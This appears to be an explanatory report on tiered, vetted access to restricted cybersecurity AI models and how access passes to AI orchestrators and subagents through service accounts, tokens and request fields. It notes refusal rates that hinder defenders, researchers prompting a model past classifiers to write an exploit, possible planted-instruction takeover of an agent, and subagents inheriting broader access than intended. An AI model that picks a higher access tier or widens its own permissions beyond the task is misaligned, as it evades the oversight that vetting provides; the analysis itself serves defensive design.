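# Tiered access to AI models when the caller is another AI

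## How access tiers work and what an AI caller changes

Under tiered access, an AI company lets some customers use more of its models' capabilities than others. It sells most of its models to anyone who pays, but for the few that could do serious damage, it reserves fuller use for people and organizations it has vetted. Cybersecurity is the main case. OpenAI announced a pilot for defenders in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026). In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing.

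A scheme of this kind is called a trusted-access program. It is divided into access tiers, each with its own entry conditions and list of permitted work. Applicants are approved after vetting, which checks their identity, organization, purpose and security. Labs also have separate usage tiers, which limit how fast a customer may send requests and how much it may spend, and which depend mainly on payment history. A company can be in the top usage tier without having any trusted access.

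### Why labs hold some models back

The usual reason for vetting is dual use, meaning that the same ability can serve both protection and harm. An exploit, for example, is working code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. A defender writes one to show that a flaw is serious and, later, that the patch works, while an attacker writes the same code to get in. Both may send a model the same request, word for word. Anthropic made this point when it launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, saying that queries that help security professionals and biologists could be dangerous in other hands. The case for vetting is that knowing who sent a request might show whether it is meant for protection or harm when the text can't.

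The labs' own results show some of the abilities at stake. OpenAI's staff used a restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find two unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Together, the flaws let an attacker corrupt memory and escape one of V8's protective layers. The same model found over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, each of which could help an intruder gain higher privileges, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that Anthropic's Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public.

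A lab can still sell such a model to everyone if it adds safeguards. Some of these are refusals that the model learned in training. Others are classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers and block or reroute the risky ones. Classifiers sometimes stop harmless requests and sometimes miss harmful ones, so a lab has to choose which error it prefers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to stop requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch.

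Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers could prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, which stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everybody until the government lifted the controls at the end of June.

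This caution also hinders legitimate defenders, many of whom were running into high refusal rates across the leading models by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Withholding a model entirely is an even blunter measure, which OpenAI took for a time with its Astra model after safety tests showed critical hacking abilities. An access tier lets a lab relax the rules for some customers and keep them strict for the rest.

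### Three ways a tier changes what the customer gets

The lightest change removes some of the blocking around a model and leaves the model itself alone. OpenAI's Daybreak program has two access tiers, Blue and Red. Blue began in August 2026 by removing the outer screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, for approved defenders. OpenAI's current help page lists more models under Blue, but not the newest ones. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse less under Blue, while GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. After approval, an administrator still has to enable the relaxed mode, and on recent models the caller then has to ask for it. A person does this with a toggle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a program does it by setting a field in the request.

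Removing the outer screening has little effect on how often the model completes advanced security requests. OpenAI measured how often each model complied with a set of requests for things like exploit chains, login bypasses and privilege escalation. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, so nearly all the refusals came from the model's training rather than the filter. The set covers only advanced requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with malware analysis or incident response, the kind of work OpenAI recommends it for.

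Red adds a separate, specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.6 Sol, partly to make it more skilled and partly to make it refuse less. It completed 95.0% of the same set of requests, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. One sample request asked for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. Of the models that OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it.

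The gain in skill is less consistent. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits. It did worse at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better on a harder exploit test at the standard limit of 300 turns. On these figures, the separate model's main benefit to customers is that it refuses fewer requests.

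OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* followed on November 5, 2026. It describes a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers could use the model at first, because of concern that it could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands.

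Anthropic lets anyone use Claude Fable, its most capable generally available model for technical work, but a weaker model answers when a classifier flags the request. Only approved organizations can use Claude Mythos, which is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. For these organizations, the arrangement is much like Blue in that they get the same model with less blocking, but under a different name.

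Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. When classifiers flagged a request to Fable 5, the request went to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This switch, which Anthropic calls a fallback, occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic says Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest.

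The fallback withholds less than it may seem to, because Opus 4.8 will still attempt many of the requests that Fable passes down. It was also among the weaker models that could find the flaws in the Amazon report. The customer loses whatever only Fable could have added.

After two upgrades, Fable and Mythos still have separate access but remain one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and approved organizations reach Mythos through verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity requests still fall back to Opus 4.8, but flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* sets out. Two models below Fable, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, now use a fallback too. They send flagged requests for exploits, penetration tests (authorized trial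 attacks) and similar work to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

### When the caller is a program

In Anthropic's own apps, a notice appears when the switch happens, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Software that uses the model through the API (application programming interface, which programs use to send requests) gets no automatic switch. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a flagged request by default returns what looks like a successful response, but it contains a refusal marker and often no text. If the developer has set up a fallback, the response names the model that answered, and for about an hour later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the weaker model.

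A programmer who knows about all of this can easily handle it, but a badly written program could treat an empty answer as a finding of no flaws, or pass on Opus 4.8's work as Fable's.

Increasingly, the program calling a model is itself an AI. An orchestrator is an AI agent that splits a task and hands parts to other agents or models. An agent it starts to do one part is a subagent. Anthropic found in its tests that Fable 5.2 can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. Nobody reads that many requests before they go out. The agents also take in material that no person typed, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that the classifiers check everything a model reads, including files and web search results.

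Vetting is poorly suited to AI callers. A lab can use it to learn something about a person's identity and purpose, but an AI orchestrator writes its own requests and may misjudge what the person wanted. OpenAI says that models running with reduced safeguards carry added risk "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment here means that the model does something nobody asked for, and checking the customer's good faith can't rule that out.

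### A bank checks an application

In a hypothetical case, a lab has vetted all 12 analysts on a bank's security team. One analyst asks an orchestrator to check an internal application for weaknesses. The orchestrator starts three subagents. The first reads the application's code, the second tests whether a flaw found in the code can be exploited, and the third writes the report through another company's product, which sends its own requests to the lab's model.

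The bank is the principal, the party on whose authority the agents act, and the analyst acts for it. A delegation chain runs from the bank through the analyst and the orchestrator to each subagent that makes a request. The chain behind the report is longer because it also includes the outside company. That company is a reseller, a business that passes its own customers' requests to a lab's model, with or without the lab's permission. A reseller can attach a safety identifier to each request, a label that lets the lab tell end users apart.

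The lab's servers receive little information about this beyond a credential, a key or token that shows which account a request belongs to. The bank's whole account is called its organization. Within an organization, OpenAI's customers set up projects for separate pieces of API work, and a program sends a project's key, a long secret string, with each request. OpenAI uses the word workspace for the shared account in which a company's staff use ChatGPT and Codex. Anthropic uses it for a division of an organization's API account, so its workspaces are closer to OpenAI's projects.

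The bank can also create a service account, a named identity for a program, so that the orchestrator doesn't run under an employee's name. The lab may still not know which analyst gave the order or which subagent is calling, and if all three subagents send the same key, it sees them as one caller.

The lab can store prompts and answers for a set time and review them later for misuse, a practice called data retention. The default for Fable and Mythos is at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the data is kept because some misuse shows up only across many requests.

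The safeguards would treat the subagents very differently. The code reader might need no special access, since Opus 5.5 accepts requests to scan source code for flaws, though fallbacks would probably be frequent on Fable. The exploit tester needs Mythos or one of OpenAI's Cyber models. On Fable its requests would go to Opus 4.8 or be refused, and under Daybreak Blue the model itself would probably decline them. The report writer needs no hacking skill, but a classifier might stop it too, because the findings it has to read may contain a working exploit.

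Of the three subagents, only the exploit tester needs the bank's special access. Attenuation is the rule that each party in a chain may pass on no more authority than it holds, and usually less. Under that rule, the exploit tester would get the restricted model and permission to attack one test system, the code reader would get the code, and the report writer would get only the findings. Whether the subagents' access is actually this limited depends on how the bank and the lab have set it up.

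The analyst's approval might cover the exploit tester, which works inside the bank on the bank's own software. The approval much less obviously covers an agent working through an outside company that the lab may never have examined. Checking the agents is also difficult, because the lab sees requests but not the bank's systems, the bank sees its systems but perhaps not every request, and the outside company sees only the report. Someone has to answer for the harm if the exploit tester strays from the test system into the live one, or if the exploit leaks through the reporting product. But the analyst typed only one instruction, and the bank, the outside company and the lab each controlled only part of what followed.

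## What a lab checks and what its approval attaches to

Before the bank's exploit-testing program can send a request to a restricted model, the bank has to apply for access, enable that access and give the program a credential. When the bank applies, the lab mostly checks the bank and its staff, but the program will hold the credential.

### What a usage tier shows

The bank probably already has an ordinary API account, which comes with a usage tier. OpenAI moves customers to higher tiers automatically as their total credit purchases grow, according to OpenAI's *Rate limits*. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Anthropic's tiers depend on usage history and account standing, and no deposit or purchase will move a customer up.

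| Lab and usage tier | How a customer gets there | Monthly limit | Requests per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $5 in total purchases | $500 | 5,000 |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 in total purchases | $5,000 | 10,000 |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 in total purchases | $200,000 | 15,000 |
| Anthropic Start | Automatic | $500 | 4,000 |
| Anthropic Build | Automatic | $1,000 | 10,000 |
| Anthropic Scale | Automatic | $200,000 | 13,000 |

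The last column gives the limits for OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Terra models and for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI also has a free tier. Anthropic starts some new customers on a lower Evaluation tier and negotiates a Custom tier with its largest customers.

An OpenAI customer that has bought $500 of credit in total may use up to $200,000 worth a month. Anyone with a working payment card can qualify, including a criminal using a stolen one. The lab can't tell from the purchase whether the customer has permission to attack the systems it wants to test. High spending can even be a bad sign, because a reseller that pools thousands of strangers behind one account would reach the top tier quickly. A small hospital's security team might never leave the bottom tier.

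Usage history offers some protection. Anthropic says its low starting limits help prevent fraud and abuse, and months of traffic give a lab something to examine. But that history doesn't qualify a customer for the restricted models, and a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access to OpenAI's Daybreak. Both labs set usage limits for whole organizations, and OpenAI also sets them for projects, so a limit doesn't show how many people or agents are sending the requests.

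### Getting into Daybreak

Any employee of a company can start an application for OpenAI's Daybreak, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. Persona, an identity-verification company, then emails the contact named on the form to carry out a Know Your Business check, the corporate version of a bank's identity check on a new customer. OpenAI then makes its own eligibility and suitability checks, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. It may ask about the company's security capabilities and the defensive work it plans to do. It also considers whether the applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which presumably favors a bank or a software maker over a lone consultant.

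The decision can cover Blue, Red or both, and most companies start with Blue. For Red, the customer must enforce single sign-on, so staff log in through their employer's central system. Access to GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval on top of Red and, by default, an IP allowlist, which means OpenAI accepts API requests for the model only from network addresses the customer has listed. The allowlist stops a thief who copied the bank's key from using it from an unlisted address, but it can't be used to distinguish between two programs inside the bank that share an address.

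The confirmation of an approval should identify the approved models, who may use them, and the organization, workspace and API project in which to start. It also covers the product surface, which is the customer's route to the model, such as Codex or the API. OpenAI lets approved "users or services" use the project's API key, so the caller may be a program.

An owner of the whole API organization, not just of the project, must then enable Daybreak for API work in that project's settings. For ChatGPT and Codex, a workspace owner leaves Daybreak off for the workspace in general and turns it on for chosen roles. Enabling it for the API has no effect on ChatGPT and Codex, and vice versa.

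OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak on a company's default API project. It doesn't give a reason, but miscellaneous traffic tends to end up in default projects, and Daybreak is supposed to be used only for the customer's internal security work.

A user's access can also depend on their organization's approval. According to OpenAI, someone with only Blue access can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra if their company has Red approval. If the company has only Blue approval, the same person would get the standard safeguards on those models. So in this case OpenAI seems to trust the company more than the individual.

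Individuals can normally apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18 and to have a paid plan, Advanced Account Security (a stricter form of login), and a physical security key whose contents can't be copied to another device. The identity check includes a government ID and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Existing members had until October 1, 2026 to meet the new login rules, a month longer than Biometric Update had reported. A member who later turns off the stricter login or no longer has a qualifying key can lose approval and has to verify their identity again.

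These rules make it hard to steal a vetted person's account. They don't show that the person is present for each request, because the hardware key protects the login and an agent can keep working long after the login.

The vetting can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected, and asked their owners to apply again.

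### Getting into the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three access tiers that include the same models, starting with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps its specialized models for Red.

| Access tier | Permitted work | Approved users | Target for a decision |
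|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None |

Some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, are off limits in every tier. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access.

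The bank's work could fall under any of the three. Confirming that a flaw is real counts as defense, while a full penetration test requires Red Team Access. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems like power grids and interbank transfer infrastructure, but operating critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify.

Defense Access requires the least evidence. The bank gives its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work and accepts the terms. It must also attest that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. Anthropic uses Persona for verification too, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*.

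For Red Team Access, an in-house team has to show that its company runs a serious security program. It can do this with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty (a standing reward for outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. The company names the team and its lead, estimates the team's size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves every test beforehand. It also has to provide evidence of the team's skill, such as staff certifications in offensive security, published research or a redacted report of an earlier test.

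A specialist testing firm can apply with much less paperwork because it needs only one item in its own name. The options range from an accreditation such as CREST to a recent credit for a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of known software flaws. These aren't equally demanding, since an accreditation means an outside body has assessed the firm, while a CVE credit shows only that the firm found a flaw.

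Smaller firms with none of these can still apply if they have been in business for a year, publish information about their testing services, have two certified testers and can document recent client work. Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval to applicants who match one of these descriptions. It also wants sources it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

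Anthropic conducts an in-depth review of every application for Specialized Access with the US government, and the applicant has to explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Members of Project Glasswing can skip this step for current models, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The same version lists factors that may count against an applicant, including a legal environment that could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because there is a higher risk that they will pass the capabilities on.

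The two upper tiers also add security requirements. Staff must use company accounts and company-controlled devices, log in with a phishing-resistant method, and undergo background checks, and the company must control outbound network traffic. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. The applicant attests to meeting all these requirements. Anthropic's Console, the website where customers manage their API accounts, enforces a few of the settings, but for requirements such as background checks, Anthropic seems to rely largely on the customer's word.

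In practice, vetting 12 analysts mostly means vetting the bank. Anthropic asks for details about the organization and the person applying. Once it approves the bank, an administrator there can add colleagues without a new application. In the two upper tiers, those colleagues must belong to the team named in the original application.

### Workspaces and seats

Anthropic gives an approved organization a grant, which an administrator attaches to particular workspaces, as Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains. On Enterprise plans, the grant is attached to a role instead, and on a Team plan it applies to everyone. As with Daybreak, the grant cannot be attached to the default workspace.

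The grant also covers only the organization that applied for it. A company's Claude account and its Console account count as separate organizations, so a bank that wants access in both has to apply twice. At OpenAI, one approval makes a company eligible in both the API and ChatGPT.

Red Team and Specialized Access have a limited number of seats, and every administrator of the organization takes one, even if they do no security work. This is probably because administrators automatically belong to every workspace and can't be removed, as Anthropic tells customers. Suppose the bank has 19 testers with Specialized Access and six other people who are administrators, which fills all 25 of its seats. If it makes anyone else an administrator, every workspace loses its access until the bank is back within the limit, and any agents working there would presumably lose theirs in the middle of a task.

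### Google's Fairwind Program

Google runs a comparable program. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a limited pilot for governments and trusted partners, and the broader Fairwind Program followed on September 2. Flynn (2026) reports in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that more than 650 partners had joined by its launch. They get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a restricted model, and CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and fixing flaws.

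Under Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google checks their security history and record of ethical conduct. Approved organizations may give access only to internal security teams and must track what each employee does with it. They must also use user-level authentication, so people sign in as themselves rather than through a shared account. Google's description of the program doesn't mention any tiers or seat limits.

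That is a clear rule for people, but it's harder to apply to an agent that starts other agents. Google may have an advantage because it supplies the agent as well as the model. When a partner uses CodeMender, Google at least knows what software is making the requests. OpenAI and Anthropic may not know this when a customer has built its own orchestrator.

### From API keys to short-lived tokens

An ordinary API key works for whoever has it. If the bank's key ends up in a public code repository or an agent's logs, a stranger may be able to use the bank's access until somebody cancels the key or it expires. Anthropic is phasing keys out of its program for this sort of reason. Defense Access still allows keys that expire within seven days, but from December 15, 2026 it won't accept static or long-lived keys and will require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication.

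Anthropic's instructions for the two upper tiers conflict about keys. In its list of things to prepare, Anthropic asks customers to replace keys at least every seven days, but in its setup steps it tells them to turn keys off. The setup steps probably take precedence, because a workspace stays inactive until it meets the requirements.

The replacement is Workload Identity Federation. A workload is a program doing a job, such as the bank's orchestrator, and federation means one organization accepts identities issued by another. The orchestrator already has an identity in the bank's systems, much as an employee does. With federation, it can use that identity to get a temporary token from the lab, so nobody has to store a permanent key.

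Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the setup. An administrator first registers an issuer, the system that certifies the identity of the bank's programs. This might be GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for software developers, or the bank's Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs its programs. The administrator then creates a service account and adds it to the workspace that has the grant. Finally, the administrator writes a rule connecting the issuer to the service account, such as "if this cluster certifies that a program is the exploit tester, let the program act as this service account".

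From then on, the exchange works like this:

1. The cluster gives the exploit tester a signed statement, called a JSON Web Token, which names the cluster and the program.
2. The program sends the statement to Anthropic and specifies the rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against the cluster's public keys and the contents against the rule. It also checks that the service account belongs to the right workspace.
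4. Anthropic returns an access token that lets the program act as the service account. The program attaches this token to its requests and repeats the exchange before the token expires.

The access token lasts for the lifetime set in the rule or twice the time left on the signed statement, whichever is shorter, but never less than a minute. For example, if the rule allows an hour but the statement has ten minutes left, the token lasts 20 minutes. A rule can set a lifetime from one minute to 24 hours, and the default is an hour. By default, a signed statement with an ID number works only once, so a thief who copies it after the program has used it can't use it again.

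A stolen token is therefore much less useful than a stolen key, but by default it grants the same access as a workspace API key. Anthropic also warns that the scheme is only as secure as the identity provider that signs the statements. An attacker who takes over the exploit tester itself, perhaps by planting instructions in a file it reads, doesn't need to steal a token, because the program will keep fetching new ones.

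OpenAI has a similar system. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity federation*, an API token acts as a service account in a particular project, and the customer can give the token fewer permissions than the account has. If more than one rule matches a request for a token, OpenAI rejects the request rather than combining the rules' permissions. But in its onboarding instructions for Daybreak, OpenAI still tells customers to use an API key from the enabled project.

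### Who is behind the token

Anthropic's *Service Accounts* defines a service account as a "pure identity", a name within an organization whose permissions come from the rules that refer to it. It has no email address, password or login of its own, and it can't touch a security key, undergo a background check or earn a certificate in penetration testing. Nearly everything the labs check before approval is a fact about a company or a person, and the account's token carries almost none of that information.

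When the exploit tester calls Mythos, Anthropic can tell that the bank's cluster vouched for a program of that name and that the program is acting as a service account in an approved workspace, but not which analyst started the job. The bank could put the analyst's name in the cluster's signed statement, and a rule could require a particular name, but the resulting token would still represent the service account. Anthropic can tell even less from a project's API key, because programs can share it.

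In one of OpenAI's examples, automated jobs from the main branch of a code repository can act as a service account. Anyone who can get a change into that branch can therefore influence what the jobs send to the model. If the service account belonged to a Daybreak project, those people could include developers without approval to use Daybreak. OpenAI's rules restrict Daybreak to approved users, but the token exchange doesn't check who wrote the change.

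OpenAI is testing a feature in Codex that lets a program act as a human user's ChatGPT account, and a single rule can cover more than one program. Several programs could then be making requests that appear to come from a vetted person's account.

This arrangement is defensible because the lab has approved the bank, and the bank decides which programs may act for it, as any employer does with its internal systems. Service accounts can also give the bank better records than a shared key would. Anthropic logs every token exchange and request against the service account, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026), so a bank that gives each agent its own account can find out later which agent did what.

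OpenAI likewise recommends a dedicated identity for each application or workload. It also advises new Daybreak customers to name the person who will run the first workflow and the person who will review it. But the bank could connect an agent's requests to an analyst only if it kept its own record of who started each job.

Anthropic doesn't say whether service accounts count toward the limits of 75 and 25 seats, and its wording supports either reading. It defines the limits as numbers of "approved users" and lets customers add only people from the named team, which suggests that only humans count. But it tells customers over the limit to reduce the number of "members" counted toward the grant, and an administrator activates a service account in a workspace by adding it as a member.

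Whether service accounts take up seats matters more as keys disappear, because a program that runs unattended will usually need a service account. If they do, a customer with 70 people in Red Team Access has room for only five service accounts and will be tempted to run many agents through each one, which would spoil the records that separate accounts are meant to provide. If they don't, the limit restricts how many people can use the tier but not how many programs can. Either way, an orchestrator could run a thousand subagents through one service account and use one seat at most.

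## What subagents receive from an orchestrator

When the bank's orchestrator starts the exploit tester, it writes a task for the subagent. The subagent also needs a model, some tools, a credential and, for this job, reduced safeguards. The lab doesn't vet the subagent at this point. Its permissions depend on the settings of the request or session it runs in, and on the project or workspace behind its credential.

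### How a request selects its access tier

Programs reach OpenAI's models mainly through the Responses API, where the caller can choose an access tier for each request. The `access_programs.cyber` field sets the tier to `standard`, `daybreak_blue` or `daybreak_red`. According to OpenAI's *WebSocket events*, a request that needs Daybreak access the caller doesn't have returns a 403 (access denied) error. If the caller leaves the field out, the outcome depends on the model.

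| Model | Result if the field is missing |
|---|---|
| Blue models, such as GPT-6 Sol | Blue if the caller has access, otherwise usually standard safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Terra and later general-purpose models | Standard safeguards |
| Cyber models | Red if the caller has access, otherwise an error |
| Models with no cybersecurity tier | Standard safeguards |

A program chooses the tier and the model separately. To use GPT-6 Cyber, it has to name that model and set the field to `daybreak_red`. For GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI tells customers to use `daybreak_blue` even if they have Red approval.

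These defaults could easily cause problems for an orchestrator that picks models for its subagents. Suppose it never sets the field and moves the code reader from GPT-6 Sol to the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. The code reader would lose its reduced refusals without triggering an error. As a partial remedy, the orchestrator can be programmed to check the same field in the response, which is null when a request falls back to standard safeguards by default.

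Model aliases can cause a similar problem. An alias is a name for whichever model OpenAI currently assigns to it. The alias in OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* has pointed to GPT-5.6-Cyber, and the one in OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* to GPT-5.6 Sol. The target can change, and it depends on the customer's approved access, as OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains. Two subagents that use the same alias with keys from different projects might therefore get different models.

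The field is also a poor way to restrain an agent, because whoever writes the request picks the value. An orchestrator that normally sends `standard` can send `daybreak_red` next time if its key belongs to a project with Red enabled. To keep an agent off Red, the bank has to give it a key from a project where Red is off.

In the Agents API, the customer chooses the tier once for a whole session. OpenAI released this service in September 2026, and it runs agents on the same software that powers Codex, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026). A session holds an agent's settings, conversation and saved work, and can continue through many turns, or cycles of work. Customers can change the model, reasoning effort and speed for later turns, but OpenAI doesn't list the access tier among the settings they can change, so a customer that wants another tier should probably start a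 new session.

### What OpenAI's subagents inherit

OpenAI's customers can run subagents inside a single Responses API request, inside an Agents API session, or in Codex on their own machines. The table's rows on tools and limits come from OpenAI's documentation, but the last row is an inference.

| | Responses API | Agents API | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | All tools in the request | Connected tools, with their credentials and restrictions, and web search settings | The parent's, unless the subagent's own settings differ |
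| Default number at once | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Default depth | No fixed limit | Not stated | 1 level |
| Access tier | Almost certainly the request's | Probably the session's | Probably set for each call |

When a developer turns on Multi-agent, a beta feature of OpenAI's Responses API, the model that receives the request becomes the root agent. It can start subagents, send them messages, wait for their results and write the final answer, all on OpenAI's servers. Each subagent has its own context (the text it is working from), but OpenAI says they all share the request's model and tools.

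The default limit of three applies to subagents active at the same time anywhere in the tree, not counting the root agent. Developers can raise it, and OpenAI sets no fixed maximum. OpenAI also sets no limit on the total number of subagents in a run, so even at the default, a run could use hundreds over its course, and some could start subagents of their own.

There is a strong case that subagents inherit the access tier here, because a request has one tier value, every subagent runs inside the request, and the action that starts a subagent gives it only a task. But this is an inference, since OpenAI describes subagents inheriting the model and the tools, not the tier.

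A long run may also take several requests, for example when an agent calls a function that the bank's own software has to carry out. Over ordinary HTTP, the software returns the result in a new request with its own settings. If the first request specified Red and the second omits the field, the waiting subagents might resume with standard safeguards. A developer can avoid this by repeating the setting in every request, or by using a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that results can go straight into the response in progress.

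OpenAI lists GPT-6.1 Sol, the Astra and Sol versions of GPT-6.2, and "all GPT-5.6 models" as supporting multi-agent. The list omits GPT-6 Cyber but may include GPT-5.6-Cyber, depending on how literally one reads "all", and OpenAI tells developers to check each model's page. A customer with only Blue approval would probably have to use GPT-5.6 Sol, since none of the three newer models refuses less under Blue.

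Subagents in the Agents API get a model and a task. OpenAI says they also inherit tools connected through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI agents to outside software), the credentials for those tools, the list of allowed tools and the web search settings. They share one filesystem with the main agent and can use its command-line tools.

The inherited credentials matter as much as the access tier. With plain inheritance, every subagent gets whatever permissions the main agent has. If the bank gives its orchestrator write access to a code repository, the code reader gets write access too, although it only needs to read. Tokens that narrow authority at each step could prevent this. The subagents also share a filesystem, so if the exploit tester saves a working exploit there, the report writer can open it, even though the two have separate contexts.

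These subagents don't get function tools, which the customer's own software runs, and this removes a useful checkpoint. In the Responses API, a subagent's function call goes back to the bank's software with the name of the agent that made it, and the software can refuse to run the call. In the Agents API, the bank has to put its checks in the MCP servers or the shared environment instead. Since October 30, eligible projects have also been able to use a model to approve or deny supported tool requests, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

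OpenAI's list of what these subagents inherit doesn't include the access tier. The tier probably covers them anyway, because the customer selects it for the whole session, including the subagents. The role of projects also suggests this. According to OpenAI's *Agents*, a saved agent, which is a reusable set of settings, belongs to one project, and the key that starts the session also belongs to a project.

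In Codex, by contrast, the customer's machine does the coordinating. *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the command-line version of Codex starts several threads, each of which makes its own calls to the Responses API. OpenAI's servers receive separate requests, which can differ in their settings.

OpenAI's *Subagents* describes how a customer can write a settings file for each kind of subagent. The file can name a different model or limit the subagent to reading files, and the subagent takes most other settings from its parent. But the user's choices during the session override the file. If an analyst has switched off approval prompts with the `--yolo` option, Codex applies that to new subagents too, even if their files set stricter defaults. The bank's limited code reader could therefore have far more freedom than its file allows.

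A user can turn on Daybreak in the settings of the command-line version, and a subagent's file accepts many of the same settings as Codex itself. So the bank may be able to turn on Daybreak for the exploit tester alone. This is a guess based on two separate sets of instructions, so the bank should test it before relying on it.

### Subagents in an Anthropic workspace

Anthropic attaches its grants to workspaces, so a subagent may not need to inherit an access tier. Any program with a credential for a workspace that has a grant can presumably use the models the grant covers with relaxed safeguards. If so, the code reader would get the relaxed safeguards by using the same key as the exploit tester.

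Anthropic also runs agents for its customers, under the name Managed Agents. According to Anthropic's *Create Session*, a session takes a snapshot of the agent's definition when it starts, and the customer can let the session use stored credentials. Each session runs in one workspace. If a credential belongs to a particular workspace, the session has to run there. If a credential can act in more than one, the caller can select the workspace in a header, a line of information sent with the request.

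A credential that works in both an ordinary workspace and one with a grant has the same weakness as an OpenAI key for a Red project. The program chooses the workspace, so a program that should stay in the ordinary one could select the one with the grant. If a managed agent delegates work within the session, the subagent presumably runs in the same workspace under the same grant.

Much the same should apply to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If its subagents send requests with the login or key of the session that started them, they get the same access as that session. On an Enterprise plan, that access would depend on the analyst's role. A subagent that uses a model the grant doesn't cover would be subject to that model's ordinary safeguards.

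All of this is inferred from how workspaces and credentials generally work, so it is less certain than the conclusion about OpenAI's Responses API. With either lab, an agent that doesn't need the higher tier shouldn't have a credential that gives access to it.

### Three ways to arrange the bank's agents

Suppose the bank has Red approval from OpenAI. Suppose also that the report writer now runs inside the bank, because having an outside company write the reports raises separate problems.

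**Every agent has the higher tier.** This is the easiest arrangement to build. The bank sends one Multi-agent request to GPT-6.2 Sol with the field set to `daybreak_red`, and the orchestrator and all three subagents refuse fewer requests.

OpenAI's server can check that the key belongs to a project with Red enabled and that the organization may use the model. For GPT-6 Cyber, it can also check the network address. The bank would have to coordinate GPT-6 Cyber agents itself, because that model isn't listed for Multi-agent. When the subagents run on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI also has their names, their places in the tree and the tasks they received. If the bank's own software starts them, OpenAI may see only a series of requests with the same key.

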